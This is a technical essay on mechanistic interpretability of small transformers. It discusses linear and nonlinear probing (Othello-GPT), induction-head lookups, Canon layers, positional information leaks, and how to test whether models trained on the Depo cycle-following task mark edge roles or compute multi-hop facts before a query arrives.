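In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of legal Othello moves without ever giving it the board. They used probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe had error rates between 25% and 29%, so the hidden layer helped much more with the trained model. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

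The linear result was even weaker than it looks, because the probes had learned very little about color. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the rest at random would be wrong only about 24% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white. They tested on separate games, whereas Li and colleagues had split individual board positions at random, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets. Their untrained baseline is less convincing because its accuracy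 of 34–37% is worse than always predicting "empty", which suggests a poorly fitted probe.

The two sets of labels differ only by whether the move number is odd or even. On odd moves black is "mine", and on even moves white is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe would have to calculate a score

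a·m + b·t + c

that is positive for black and negative for white. The scores of the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do those of the two white cases. But c can't be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can solve the problem from m and t.

A nonlinear probe can combine m and t itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suggests that the successful probe of Li and colleagues did this. Nanda fitted one linear probe for black and white to odd moves only, and another to even moves only. Both were almost perfect, and they were nearly opposites of each other. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" even from a one-layer model. The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the information was present, but it also did part of the computation.

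The same thing could happen with Depo. Suppose a model numbers the nodes around the cycle, starting from the first name in the list. If a researcher numbers them from node A instead, the two sets of numbers differ by a shift that changes with every list. A linear probe for the researcher's numbers would fail even though the model had numbered the whole cycle. Sesodia and colleagues avoided this problem by using node names as labels, which do not depend on a starting point. But they report only linear probes, so a node they could not decode may still be present in another form.

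## Testing whether the model tells sources from targets in the list

Positional parsing matters in Depo because every name occurs twice in the list. Take the example from before:

H B, D A, F C, G D, A F, E G, C H, B E

The commas are only there for readability. Allen-Zhu's format has no separator between edges, so only position distinguishes the F before C, which is a source, from the F after A, which is a target.

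A model that ignored whether a name was a source or a target would often give the wrong answer, even with one hop from F. The token after F is C where F is the source, but E where F is the target, because the pair "E G" follows "A F". An induction head, an attention head that retrieves whatever followed the most recent copy of the current token, would pick E, but the correct answer is C. A name's source and target copies are equally likely to come last, so on long lists this head would be right only about half the time.

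The model also needs to know which name in each pair is the source and which is the target. Without the direction, one hop from A could lead to F or to D. More hops don't resolve this, except halfway around the cycle, where both directions reach the same node. On an eight-node cycle, four hops from A lead to B either way. An eight-hop question on a sixteen-node cycle therefore cannot show whether a model has the direction right.

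If a model answers well over half of the one-hop questions correctly, its answers must depend on direction. A probe can also test whether, as Allen-Zhu's remark suggests, the model marks each name as a source or a target while it processes the list.

### From a mark to a lookup

With positional parsing, the lower layers would mark each name's vector as a source or a target. The model would then do the usual two-layer lookup, in which C in sixth place takes in its left neighbor F, and the F in the question then attends to C.

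But E in eleventh place also has an F on its left, and this is where the mark matters. Suppose that a matching left neighbor adds 10 to a token's attention score and a target mark adds 4. C then scores 14 and E scores 10, while no other token scores more than 4, so C gets about

e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + e¹⁰) ≈ 98%

of the attention. The mark could also act earlier, by letting only targets copy their left neighbor. A probe would then find the left neighbor at targets but not at sources.

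*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs, are enough for an ordinary induction head. In its construction, the first layer needs only relative position and the second needs only content. A Depo lookup also has to distinguish sources from targets. If the second layer still uses only content, an earlier layer must have written this distinction into the vectors, where a probe could find it.

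A single attention layer needs far more capacity for this kind of lookup. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove this with an input that looks much like an edge list:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Each f is a 0 or a 1. One of the e's is a question mark and the rest are 0, and the model has to output the f that follows the question mark. An attention head takes a weighted average over all tokens, and in a single layer this average splits into a part that depends only on the f's and a part that depends only on the e's. If Alice knows all the f's and Bob knows which e is the question mark, Alice can send Bob the first part in a message whose length is proportional to m·p, where m is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision. Bob then adds the second part and obtains the answer. Because Alice doesn't know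 which f Bob needs, her message has to carry information about all k of them. With h heads, the product h·m·p must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the list.

With two layers, h and m can stay constant and p only needs to grow logarithmically with the length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, cites the same kind of limit as the reason its induction heads use more than one layer.

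The proof no longer works if each token already carries its left neighbor when attention begins, because the e's and f's are then mixed. A Canon layer mixes them in this way:

h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h_(t−3)

Here h_t is the vector at token t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because each coordinate has its own weights, later layers can separate a token's own name from those of its neighbors. Using a single weight per neighbor instead can reduce performance, according to Allen-Zhu. In Allen-Zhu's 500-token copying test, a one-layer model with Canon layers and a two-layer model both reached 100% with vectors of only 16 coordinates.

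A Canon layer replaces only the copying step. It passes the left neighbor to both sources and targets, so the model still needs a way to distinguish them.

### A probe for the two roles

To look for the mark, a researcher records the vector h at the last token of each name in the list, after every layer, and labels it "source" or "target". The linear probe is

p(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

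Half of the names are sources, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about the same. Selectivity therefore cannot go much above 0.5. The threshold that Sesodia and colleagues used for sixteen nodes would require a nearly perfect probe here, so a threshold of 0.4, or about 90% accuracy, seems more sensible. Fitting the probe on some names and testing it on others also helps, because a general mark for "source" should look the same on names the probe has never seen.

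If the probe fails, the model may still tell sources from targets by their distance from the name in the question. With single-token names, that name comes an even number of tokens after every target in its list and an odd number after every source. RoPE makes attention depend on distance, so in principle a model could attend more to targets during the lookup without marking them as targets.

Some names in Sesodia and colleagues' lists have two digits, so the lists need separators to distinguish "1 2" from "12". A model could probably also use nearby separators to tell whether each name is a source or a target, which makes these lists less suitable for testing positional parsing.

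A probe's success can also be misleading. With single-token names, "source or target" is the same label as "odd or even place", so anything that reveals a token's place could raise the probe's accuracy. Some information about place is present before training.

### Position leaks in untrained models

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors into untrained, frozen transformers that had a causal mask but no position encoding. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict each token's place in a sequence of 512. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 places. The probes' average errors were between 40 and 100 places, and were smaller in models with more layers.

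The causal mask explains this. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so token m receives roughly the average of the first m tokens. Averaging many random vectors cancels more of their variation than averaging a few, and the variance of the attention output at place m is

d²σ⁴ / m,

where d is the length of the vectors and σ is the spread of the initial weights. With d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the values that Chi and colleagues used, the variance is about 0.094 at the first token, 0.047 at the second and 0.0009 at the hundredth. Without the mask, every token would average over the whole sequence and the variance would be the same everywhere.

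Such a leak reveals much less about whether a place is odd or even than about its rough position. The variance falls by only 1% between places 100 and 101, and a probe that is off by 40 places cannot tell a source from the target next to it. The variance falls much faster at the start of a list, by a quarter between the third and fourth places, so the risk is greater with eight edges than with the hundreds in Allen-Zhu's tests. The risk is also greater with nonlinear probes, since a linear probe cannot turn one steadily falling number into a label that alternates.

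Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, describe another leak. Neighboring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors point in similar directions. For a given token, they measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector. In untrained six-layer models, this happened 48% of the time before the first layer, about chance level, and 98% after it.

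Zuo and colleagues then fitted nonlinear probes for position on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4. In untrained models, probes on the raw vectors failed, with correlations between predicted and true position of zero or below. Probes that received only each vector's similarity to the last one reached correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 after the first layer, though their typical error was still about three places in a sequence of 32.

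Chi and colleagues may have succeeded with raw vectors because they drew all their inputs from the same random distribution, so their probe was never tested on new symbols. If so, testing on unseen names should remove much of the leak from a Depo probe. It would not remove all position information from a trained model, since Zuo and colleagues' raw vectors predicted position with correlations of up to 0.85 after training, even on unseen digits. Neither group probed for odd and even positions, so it is unknown how much these leaks would raise the accuracy of a source-target probe.

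RoPE does not close the leak. Its attention scores depend only on distance, but softmax divides each weight by a sum over all tokens so far, and this sum has more terms at later tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) separates this effect from position information that arrives through the residual stream. The method measures the absolute-position information in an attention head, removes the causal mask and measures again. The mask's share is

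1 − (information without the mask) / (information with the mask).

The split is approximate, because removing the mask from a trained model also changes its other computations.

The mask alone seems to give a model incomplete information about position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that models without position encoding could learn to favor the beginning of a sequence but not the end, while models with RoPE could learn to favor either.

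The problem is worst in GPT-2-style models, which learn a separate vector for each position. If these vectors have 768 dimensions, the vectors for hundreds of positions can be linearly independent even before training, so a linear probe can learn almost any labeling of those positions. An untrained model with the same position encoding is therefore an essential control.

### Separating the role from the place

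Longer names make a stronger test possible. Suppose that D takes two tokens and every other name takes one. The list then begins

H, B, D₁, D₂, A, F, C, G, D₁, D₂, …

A is the fourth name, and so a target, but it is the fifth token. If we use the position of each name's last token, odd and even positions give the wrong role for five of the sixteen names in the full list, from the first D to G. They match the roles again from the second D onward. A probe that uses only token position would score 11/16, or 69%. In a long list where each name is equally likely to have one or two tokens, its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

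Depo2, whose names have five to seven tokens, is almost as good. If the three lengths are equally likely, a name has an odd number of tokens with probability 2/3. After k different names, the probabilities of an even and an odd total differ by only (1/3)^k, which is less than half a percent after five names. The model can still detect where each name ends from its distinctive last token, but it has to count names rather than tokens.

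Packing several problems into one window tests where this count begins. With single-token names, a problem with n edges and t questions takes

1 + 2n + 4t

tokens, which is always an odd number. A problem with eight edges and eight questions takes 49. The first source is token 2 in the first problem and token 51 in the second, so odd and even swap roles from one problem to the next. The model has to count from the latest start marker, or use some other method that the shift does not upset.

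A researcher could train one model on all of these formats, fit the probe on single-token names in the first problem of a window, and apply it elsewhere without refitting. No one seems to have published results from such an experiment. The accuracies below are what an ideal probe would score using only the information in the left column.

| Information the probe reads | First problem, single-token names | Names of one or two tokens | Second problem, single-token names |
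|---|---|---|---|
| Source or target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Odd or even token, counted from the start of the window | 100% | about 50% | 0% |
| Odd or even token, counted from the start of the problem | 100% | about 50% | 100% |

A score near zero would be as informative as a high one, because it would show that the probe had found a real signal that tracks something other than role. A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The model might mark roles in both formats but along different directions in its vectors, in which case a probe fitted separately on the new format would succeed.

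Even 100% probe accuracy everywhere would not show whether the model represents the direction of each edge or only tracks whether each name is odd- or even-numbered. Each problem contains an even number of names, including those in its questions and answers, so the odd-even count matches the roles throughout the window. Training on two kinds of list, with a marker at the start showing whether each edge gives its source or its target first, could separate the two possibilities. An odd-numbered name would then be a source in some lists and a target in others, so a probe that read only the count would score 50% across both kinds.

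### Evidence from Canon layers

If finding the neighboring name is a major obstacle in Depo, Canon layers should help, and they do. Allen-Zhu reports that they increase the reasoning depth of RoPE models by a factor of two to four while adding only about 0.5% more parameters. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights help notably.

The best evidence that local information matters is that adding Canon layers raised the performance of models without position encoding from near zero to the level of RoPE models. Without Canon layers, these models have little information about which name comes just before another. Adding ALiBi, which weakens attention to distant tokens, improved them much less. With Canon layers, models that used RoPE on only a quarter of their dimensions did better than those with full RoPE or none, so RoPE's main contribution without Canon layers may well be to help attention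 find nearby tokens.

But easier parsing cannot be the whole explanation. In some Depo2 runs, the learning curves for one-hop questions were almost identical with and without Canon layers, while those for two to sixteen hops were much better with them. A one-hop question already requires the model to join the tokens of each name, find the right pair and get its direction right, so parsing evidently did not hold back the models without Canon layers in those runs.

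The size of the improvement supports the same conclusion. A Canon layer can save about one attention layer in a one-hop lookup, which is little in a model with eight or twelve layers. Allen-Zhu also tried Canon layers in the first block only, where they could help assemble names from their tokens, but this gave only a small part of the benefit. An edge in Depo2 spans ten to fourteen tokens, so one Canon layer, which reaches back three tokens, cannot connect a whole source name to its target.

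Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers speed up learning. Depo models learn one-hop questions first, then two-hop questions, and so on. According to Allen-Zhu, new layers trained on top of a frozen model that has learned k − 1 hops fail to learn k hops. The frozen layers may have discarded information that only the next hop requires, such as whether a token belongs to a question or an answer. The lower layers and the information at earlier tokens therefore have to keep changing while the higher layers learn. Canon layers give the training signal a short path between neighboring tokens at every layer.

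The first-block experiment and the learning curves fit this account, but they do not measure the training signal. Allen-Zhu describes the difference as one of learning speed, and expects that ordinary RoPE models could reach similar accuracy on Depo2 with unlimited training. A fair probing comparison would therefore match the models by one-hop accuracy rather than by training steps. Otherwise, a weaker mark in the model without Canon layers might only mean that it had learned less so far.

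### Two models that use place to route information

Researchers have found a circuit with separate codes for place and identity in a related task. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer that learns made-up functions from its prompt. The prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give the example

B S D = pink blue pink.

Here the function S outputs the color of the symbol on its right, then the color of the one on its left, then the color of the one on its right again. The correct answer to A S B is "blue red blue". The model solved 94% of new problems of this kind.

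The circuit tags the word "pink" in the example with D's place, which is third. It tags the word "blue" in the definition of B with B's place in the new question, which is also third. An attention head in the decoder matches the two places and outputs "blue". The rule works for any colors because the model handles places separately from names, much as a general mark for "source" would work for any node.

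To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the place codes of the two symbols in the question at one point in the circuit. Attention moved to the wrong color as predicted, while random shuffling did not produce the same systematic shift. Accuracy fell only to 76%, probably because other heads do similar work. The same kind of intervention would test whether a Depo model uses its source and target marks.

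The circuit also suggests how a Depo model could count from the start of a problem. The word "pink" receives the positions of both D and S, and Tang and colleagues propose that a later head compares the two to compute D's position within the example. A Depo model might similarly compare a name's position with that of the latest start marker. However, Tang and colleagues' model receives position codes with its input, whereas a RoPE model has to derive them itself. The part of their model that reads the prompt also has no causal mask.

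Their probing also gives a reason for caution, because linear probes for the identity of the function stayed at chance throughout the model even though it applied the functions correctly. The model carried out the rule by routing information between tokens, apparently without storing a label for it. This routing was also rigid, and accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol from second to first place. A Depo model that relies on odd and even places might fail just as badly if a researcher inserted one extra token into the list.

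Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a two-layer model with one attention head per layer to apply a listed permutation. The input is sixteen items followed by a permutation, written as a list of place numbers. In a shorter example with the items P Q R and the permutation 3 1 2, the correct output is R P Q. The attention maps show that in the first layer, each number in the permutation attends to the item at that place, so the token "3" picks up R. They also show that in the second layer, the output tokens attend to the permutation and copy these items in order.

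This format is easier to parse than Depo's. Each number appears only once in the permutation, and its position in the list gives the other half of the source-target pair, so the model doesn't need to identify which of two copies of a name is the source. The maps also cover only one application of the permutation.

Gopalani and Hu's model went through a stage of outputting the right items in the wrong order before it solved the task. A Depo model might go through a similar stage and answer one-hop questions with either neighbor of the start node. Asked for "one hop from A", it would answer F about half the time and D the other half. A researcher could save copies of the model during training and check whether the source-target mark becomes readable around the time the model stops answering D.

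## Testing what the model has worked out before the first query

The causal mask blocks information from later tokens, so the vectors for tokens in the list are the same whichever question follows. If a probe can read two-hop successors from those vectors, the model computed them without information about the node or number of hops in the question. A researcher can check that the mask works by running the same list with two different questions. The list's vectors should be identical in both runs.

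This applies only before the first question about a permutation, so the last relevant token is the one that ends the final name in the list.

### Where a joined fact can sit

Take the list from the comparison of algorithms:

C H, A F, G D, F C, D A, B E, H B, E G

The obvious place to look for a node's two-hop successor is the target token in its own pair. For F, this is the C in "F C". The pair "C H" came earlier, so the model can look up H at this C, and π²(F) = H. For A, it is the F in "A F", where the model cannot look up C because "F C" comes later. Across the whole list, the target token can hold the two-hop successor for four of the eight nodes (F, D, H and E), but not for A, C, G and B.

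A target token can hold its own node's h-hop successor only if all h edges on the path have appeared, so its own edge must come last. In a random order, each edge is equally likely to be last, so the probability is 1/h. With 375 nodes and eight hops, only about 47 target tokens can meet this condition.

The model can still store the other facts, because the last of the h edges can always hold the result. The C in "F C" comes right after F and can attend to the earlier "A F", which shows that A leads to F. It can therefore hold the fact that A reaches C in two hops.

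| Pair | Two-hop facts that become available |
|---|---|
| C H, A F and G D | None |
| F C | A to C, F to H |
| D A | G to A, D to F |
| B E | None |
| H B | C to B, H to E |
| E G | B to G, E to D |

On average, an h-hop fact on a cycle of N nodes becomes available at pair

h(N + 1) / (h + 1).

For two hops and eight nodes this gives six, which is also the average in the table. With 375 nodes, two-hop facts become available around pair 251 on average and eight-hop facts around pair 334. The model would have to wait even longer to number the nodes around the cycle. A node halfway around from the starting point is 187 edges away, and the last of those edges comes at pair 374 on average, so only the last few tokens could hold most of the numbers.

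The mask does not rule out pointer doubling. Suppose the model has all its two-hop facts and needs a four-hop fact. The last of the four edges to appear is also the last edge in its half of the path, so that edge's target token already holds the two-hop fact for that half. The two-hop fact for the other half became available at an earlier token, and one lookup joins them. The difficulty is that a single token may have to complete as many as h different h-hop facts, each with its own lookup, while other tokens complete none.

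Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. Their model receives a permutation and a shuffled string and must restore the original order. If P Q R has become R P Q, the model must produce P at the first position, but that position holds R and cannot attend to the P after it. A transformer with a causal mask and no MLPs therefore cannot restore the string within its input, however many layers it has. Two layers are enough if the mask is removed or if blank tokens follow the input.

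So the proof limits which tokens can hold the result, and later tokens remove the limit. On Depo, a researcher could therefore put blank tokens between the list and the first question, where each could attend to all the edges. If accuracy on long questions then rose, a lack of such tokens had probably been limiting it.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, give some idea of how much the causal mask lowers accuracy. They trained eight-layer models to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. Letting the tokens of the problem attend in both directions raised the accuracy of direct answers by 8.4 ± 7.1 percentage points on problems no larger or deeper than those in training, and by 2.8 ± 2.5 points on deeper problems of the same size. The problem text seems to include the statement being tested,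 so some of the gain may come from letting the rules attend to that query.

### What preparation buys

A chain of lookups can never be longer than the number of layers, even if some of the lookups happen at tokens before the query, because each layer can read only what the previous layer produced. For example, a question token in layer 5 can read only what earlier tokens held after layer 4.

When a model jumps from A to C and then to B, the second jump uses a fact about C, which is not in the question. The list tokens can compute such facts for all nodes in parallel, before the query. In the ideal case, the first layer copies each source name into its target, the next four layers build facts for two, four, eight and sixteen hops, and the model uses the question token to look up the sixteen-hop answer in layer 6. Following one arrow per layer would take seventeen layers.

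This is indirect evidence for preprocessing in Allen-Zhu's models that are too shallow to follow sixteen arrows one by one. Those models must join edges somewhere, and the list tokens are the natural place. The main alternative is that a single token collects a large part of the list and its MLP joins the edges, which seems hard with 75 or more nodes. The argument does not apply to models that handle only a few hops, which have enough layers to do everything after the question arrives.

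Several questions can also share the same prepared facts. A transformer runs every layer on every list token anyway, so preparing them takes no extra computing time. With ten questions per permutation, there are ten chances for training to reinforce this preparation.

### A probe for the list tokens

Each pair can complete facts in two directions, so the probe needs two kinds of label. For the fact that F reaches H, the researcher records the vector at the C in "F C" and uses H as the label. For the fact that A reaches C, the label has to be A, the node two hops before the token, because the endpoint, C, is the token's own name and would be useless as a label.

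Even with the right labels, a probe can score well for the wrong reason. Each name is the target of only one edge, so a name that has already appeared as a target can't be the target of a later edge. Suppose a list has sixteen nodes and the probe reads the target token of pair t, looking for the two-hop successor of that pair's source. If the next edge on the path has not appeared yet, the answer must be one of the 16 − t names that have not yet been targets. If it has appeared, the answer is one of the t − 1 earlier targets. The model can tell which case applies by whether the target's name has appeared earlier in the list. The table shows how often a random guess among the remaining candidates would be right, ignoring a few further exclusions.

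| Pair | Chance that the next edge came earlier | Accuracy of a guess if it did | Accuracy of a guess if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 100% | 7% |
| 8 | 47% | 14% | 13% |
| 12 | 73% | 9% | 25% |
| 15 | 93% | 7% | 100% |

At pair 15, a probe could be perfectly accurate about an edge that the model has not read. A control with shuffled labels would miss this, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the names in each list.

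A model can rule out even more if it uses the fact that the permutation is a single cycle, as in the earlier example of predicting names in this list. After the first six pairs, the two missing edges must be H → B and E → G. The E in "B E" could therefore encode G as the two-hop successor of B before "E G" appears, which brings the count to five edges out of eight. Similarly, in the order that begins with H B, the model could infer B → E after the sixth pair, so the final E is not strictly the first token that can encode the two-hop successor of H.

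The model needs the size of the cycle to make this inference. The inference works with a fixed set of sixteen nodes, but not reliably in Allen-Zhu's format, where the size varies and another pair could always follow.

A researcher can avoid the trap by scoring the two cases separately at each position and comparing each score with that of the best guess for that case and position. Leaving out the start of the list and the last few pairs also helps. The edges whose continuation comes later then serve as a control, since the probe should do no better than guessing on them.

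Swapping two pairs is an even more direct test. In the list above, "A F" comes before "F C", so the F in "A F" cannot encode C until the researcher swaps the pairs. The swap leaves the permutation unchanged, so a probe that finds C only afterward has detected a lookup. No published experiment on Depo seems to have done this.

### Dependencies in school mathematics

The closest published evidence that models work things out before a question appears comes from Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu trained models, mainly a twelve-layer GPT-2 with rotary position encoding, on artificial school math problems. A problem might state that each dance studio has 17 daypacks and that another quantity is the sum of two others. The statements come in random order, followed by the question. The model then writes out a solution. The solutions used in training compute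 only the quantities needed for the answer.

One probe tested whether quantity X depends on quantity Y, directly or through other quantities. This is similar to asking in Depo whether one node can reach another along the arrows, except that a quantity can depend on several others. The text given to the model ended before the question. The probe was right for 98.5% to 99.7% of pairs, both those with a dependency and those without. Always answering "no" would have been right 83% of the time overall. Accuracy was about as high when the solution did not need X, and much lower when the probe was applied to an untrained model.

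Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model works out all the dependencies before any question arrives, but their experiment does not quite show this. There are too many possible quantities to train a separate probe for each, so the researchers appended the names of X and Y to the text and read the vector after them. The appended names are effectively a question. The model has learned to work out what the quantity in a question depends on, so it could use all twelve layers to do the same for X when it reaches that name. High accuracy shows that the model can produce the fact when given the names, but not that it had already stored it.

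The probe was also more flexible than an ordinary linear one. The researchers trained a small change to the input embeddings as well as a linear classifier on the last layer, and they fitted both for 100,000 steps, as long as the model itself trained on the easier of the two sets of problems. Fitting the same probe to an untrained model is a good control for this flexibility, but it cannot distinguish a fact the trained model has stored from one it computes when it processes the names.

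Depo allows a cleaner test. It has few enough nodes to use them directly as labels, so a researcher can probe the list tokens without appending anything.

Another of their probes predicted whether the solution would need a given quantity, using the vector after the question but before the first step of the solution. It was right 94.7% to 99.8% of the time on ordinary problems. Its errors also matched the model's own mistakes. On problems where the researchers had replaced the original question with a new one, the model sometimes computed a quantity it did not need. The probe had correctly labeled only 17% to 49% of these quantities as unnecessary, while its accuracy across all quantities in those problems was 90% to 96%. This links the model's plan to what it then writes, though the researchers report no similar comparison for the dependencies before the question.

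In a twenty-layer model, this probe succeeded in lower layers for quantities closely connected to the question and only in higher layers for more distant ones. This pattern does not show whether the model traces the dependencies before or after reading the question. It would be consistent with tracing them afterward, but also with tracing them beforehand, since facts about long chains would still be ready only in higher layers.

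The conference version leaves out the technical details of these probes, but in it Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that the full paper went through the conference's review. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, criticizes the training and test problems as extremely unnatural. That is a serious objection to general claims about mathematical ability, but it matters much less for the question of when a model computes a fact.

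### Preparation or by-product?

Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe working out the dependencies as a skill the model did not need for its training data. The skill could still be useful when the question comes last. The model then has no information about which quantities will matter until it reaches the question, so preparing all of them would help with whichever question follows. Training can reinforce this even when only the answers count toward the loss, because the error at an answer passes back through attention to the earlier tokens.

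A probe can also find a fact at a list token even if no later token uses it. This can happen because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, in both the list and the question. Suppose a Depo model answers one-hop questions about F with an attention head that finds the token whose left neighbor is F. The same head also runs at the F in "A F". If "F C" came earlier in the list, the head may retrieve C there too, and a probe at that F would find the two-hop successor of A.

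The two explanations predict that a probe will find different facts. A forward lookup of this kind produces only the four facts in the eight-node list that a pair's own target token can hold. To answer any question, the model also needs the other four, such as the fact that A reaches C, which require a backward lookup. If a probe finds both groups, preparation is the better explanation, unless the model also uses backward lookups when it answers questions.

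Researchers could also train a second model in which errors at the answers do not propagate back to the list tokens. Training could then no longer adjust the computation at those tokens to improve later predictions, so any fact still readable there would be a by-product. In Depo, however, this might remove even the first step, copying each source name into its target, and the model could fail the task altogether.

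Either test works best on a model trained only on the answers, which has no reason to join edges just to predict the list.

### Why Brevo is only a partial analogy

Allen-Zhu compares the preprocessing in Depo with Brevo, where the model lists everything a node q depends on, in a valid order. If v depends on u and q depends on v, the answer is u, then v.

The comparison rests on Allen-Zhu's argument that the model must settle the whole order before it writes the first node. But the model can write a correct first node without knowing the full order, because it only has to find one node that q depends on and that has no dependencies of its own. Training may push the model further, since predicting the first node well requires weighing all the possible first nodes, but this still is not a complete order. The mathematics probes show that a model can identify the full set of necessary quantities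 before it starts writing, but not that it has put them in order.

The timing also differs, because in Brevo the model plans after it has read q, while the remark about Depo concerns work done before any question. Even a complete plan in Brevo would therefore be little evidence about preprocessing in Depo.

### What PermuFormer's probes can and cannot show

Timing also matters for the probes in *PermuFormer*, which begin at the equals sign, the last token before the model starts writing. The probes could already recover a permutation's length there. They could recover its parity only once the model was writing its intermediate tokens. The permutation's order became readable gradually as the model wrote those tokens, and even at the end the probe explained only about 80% of the variation in order.

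However, the property's name comes before the equals sign in the prompt, so the model could have computed the length after reading that length was the property requested. A better place to probe is the marker that closes the permutation, just before the property's name. The model was trained on 32 such properties, and at that marker it has no information about which one will follow. The model and its data are public, so it would be easy to test whether the model computes the length before the property is named.

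A permutation's notation also affects what probes can read early. Probes could read the number of cycles at the equals sign when the prompt listed the permutation cycle by cycle, but only much later for the other notations. A Depo list is closer to the other notations, because its shuffled edges do not show the cycle directly.

A probe finds length before parity, even though parity follows directly from length. *PermuFormer* suggests that parity may be present in a nonlinear form. An approximate length is also of little use for finding parity, because an error of one gives the wrong answer. Among permutations of eleven items, a probe that explains 95% of the variation in length is still typically off by about 1.4, so a high score for length doesn't show that the estimate is accurate enough to give parity.

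The same problem would affect a probe for cycle numbers in Depo. On a cycle of 375 nodes, a probe that explained 95% of the variation would still have a typical error of about 24 places. The model could not use such a rough number to answer a question, so the researcher should report how often the probe gets the exact number right.

### Removing the list before the questions

In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) forced models to prepare for questions by taking away the list before asking any. They trained models that combine attention with state-space layers, which store what they read in a memory of fixed size. The model reads a list of up to 75 nodes and 300 tokens in four windows of 75 tokens. After each window, it loses direct access to those tokens and keeps only the memory. It then gets ten questions of up to sixteen hops.

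Before each window disappears, the model can run through it once, twice or four times to improve the memory. The researchers call these extra passes "sleep". The model then answers each question in a single ordinary pass, so the runs differ only in how much computation it does before the questions.

With one pass, the model made little progress on questions of four or more hops. With two passes, it got stuck at eight or more hops. It needed four passes to begin improving at sixteen hops within the training budget. On a full-size cycle, two consecutive edges fall in the same window only about a quarter of the time, so the model has to use its memory of earlier windows for most joins.

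This is good evidence that computation before the questions can help a model answer questions with many hops. Storing the 75 separate edges takes about the same memory regardless of the number of hops, so memory size alone does not explain the difference. Allen-Zhu likewise attributes the weak multi-hop reasoning of models with fixed-size memories to errors that build up in compression and retrieval, not to a lack of memory.

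The experiment does not show what the extra passes put into the memory. The number of hops the model can handle roughly doubles with each increase in passes, which suggests pointer doubling, but each pass contains several layers, and Lee and colleagues report only the loss on Depo. They did not probe the memory for two-hop or four-hop facts. The extra passes may instead store the individual edges in a form that is easier to look up. An ordinary transformer can still attend to the whole list when the query arrives, so it has less need to compute anything in advance than these models did.

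## Tracing the steps between the query and the answer

To trace the steps after the query, Sesodia and colleagues compared looped models with untied ones, in which every layer has its own weights.

An L × T looped model has a block of L layers that runs T times, and each run is one iteration. The main comparison is between a looped 4 × 8 model with 3.22 million parameters and an untied 32-layer model with 25.72 million. Both apply 32 layers to every token and took about 329 minutes to train on the same type of hardware.

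### Which models solve the task

The researchers trained most models from five random starting points, or seeds. For the 16-node task, the table shows how many of the seeds produced a model that solved it at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. For 32 nodes, it shows how many hops the model mastered with each of three seeds.

| Task and training | Looped 4 × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
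|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.001, extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, learning rate 0.0003 | 6, 0 and 1 hops | 1, 1 and 1 hops |

The number of layers applied does not fully explain the results at 0.001. Among the models that apply 32 layers, the 8 × 4, 4 × 8 and 2 × 16 models each solved the task in at least four of five seeds, but the 16 × 2 model never solved it. Among the models that apply 16 layers, the 4 × 4 and 2 × 8 models solved it in two of five seeds, while the 8 × 2 and untied models did not solve it in any.

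At a learning rate of 0.0003, most of the gap between the looped and untied models disappears, though the looped model still solved the task sooner, after 45,000 steps on average against 55,000. An untied model can therefore solve the task. On sixteen nodes, the advantage of looping is that training succeeds over a wider range of learning rates.

The score of five out of five at 0.001 is somewhat inflated because it comes from the test used during training, which allows some copying from earlier answers. One of the five looped seeds answered only 65% of four-hop questions correctly when they came first, with no earlier answers to copy. If we count that seed as a failure, the comparison is four to none, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

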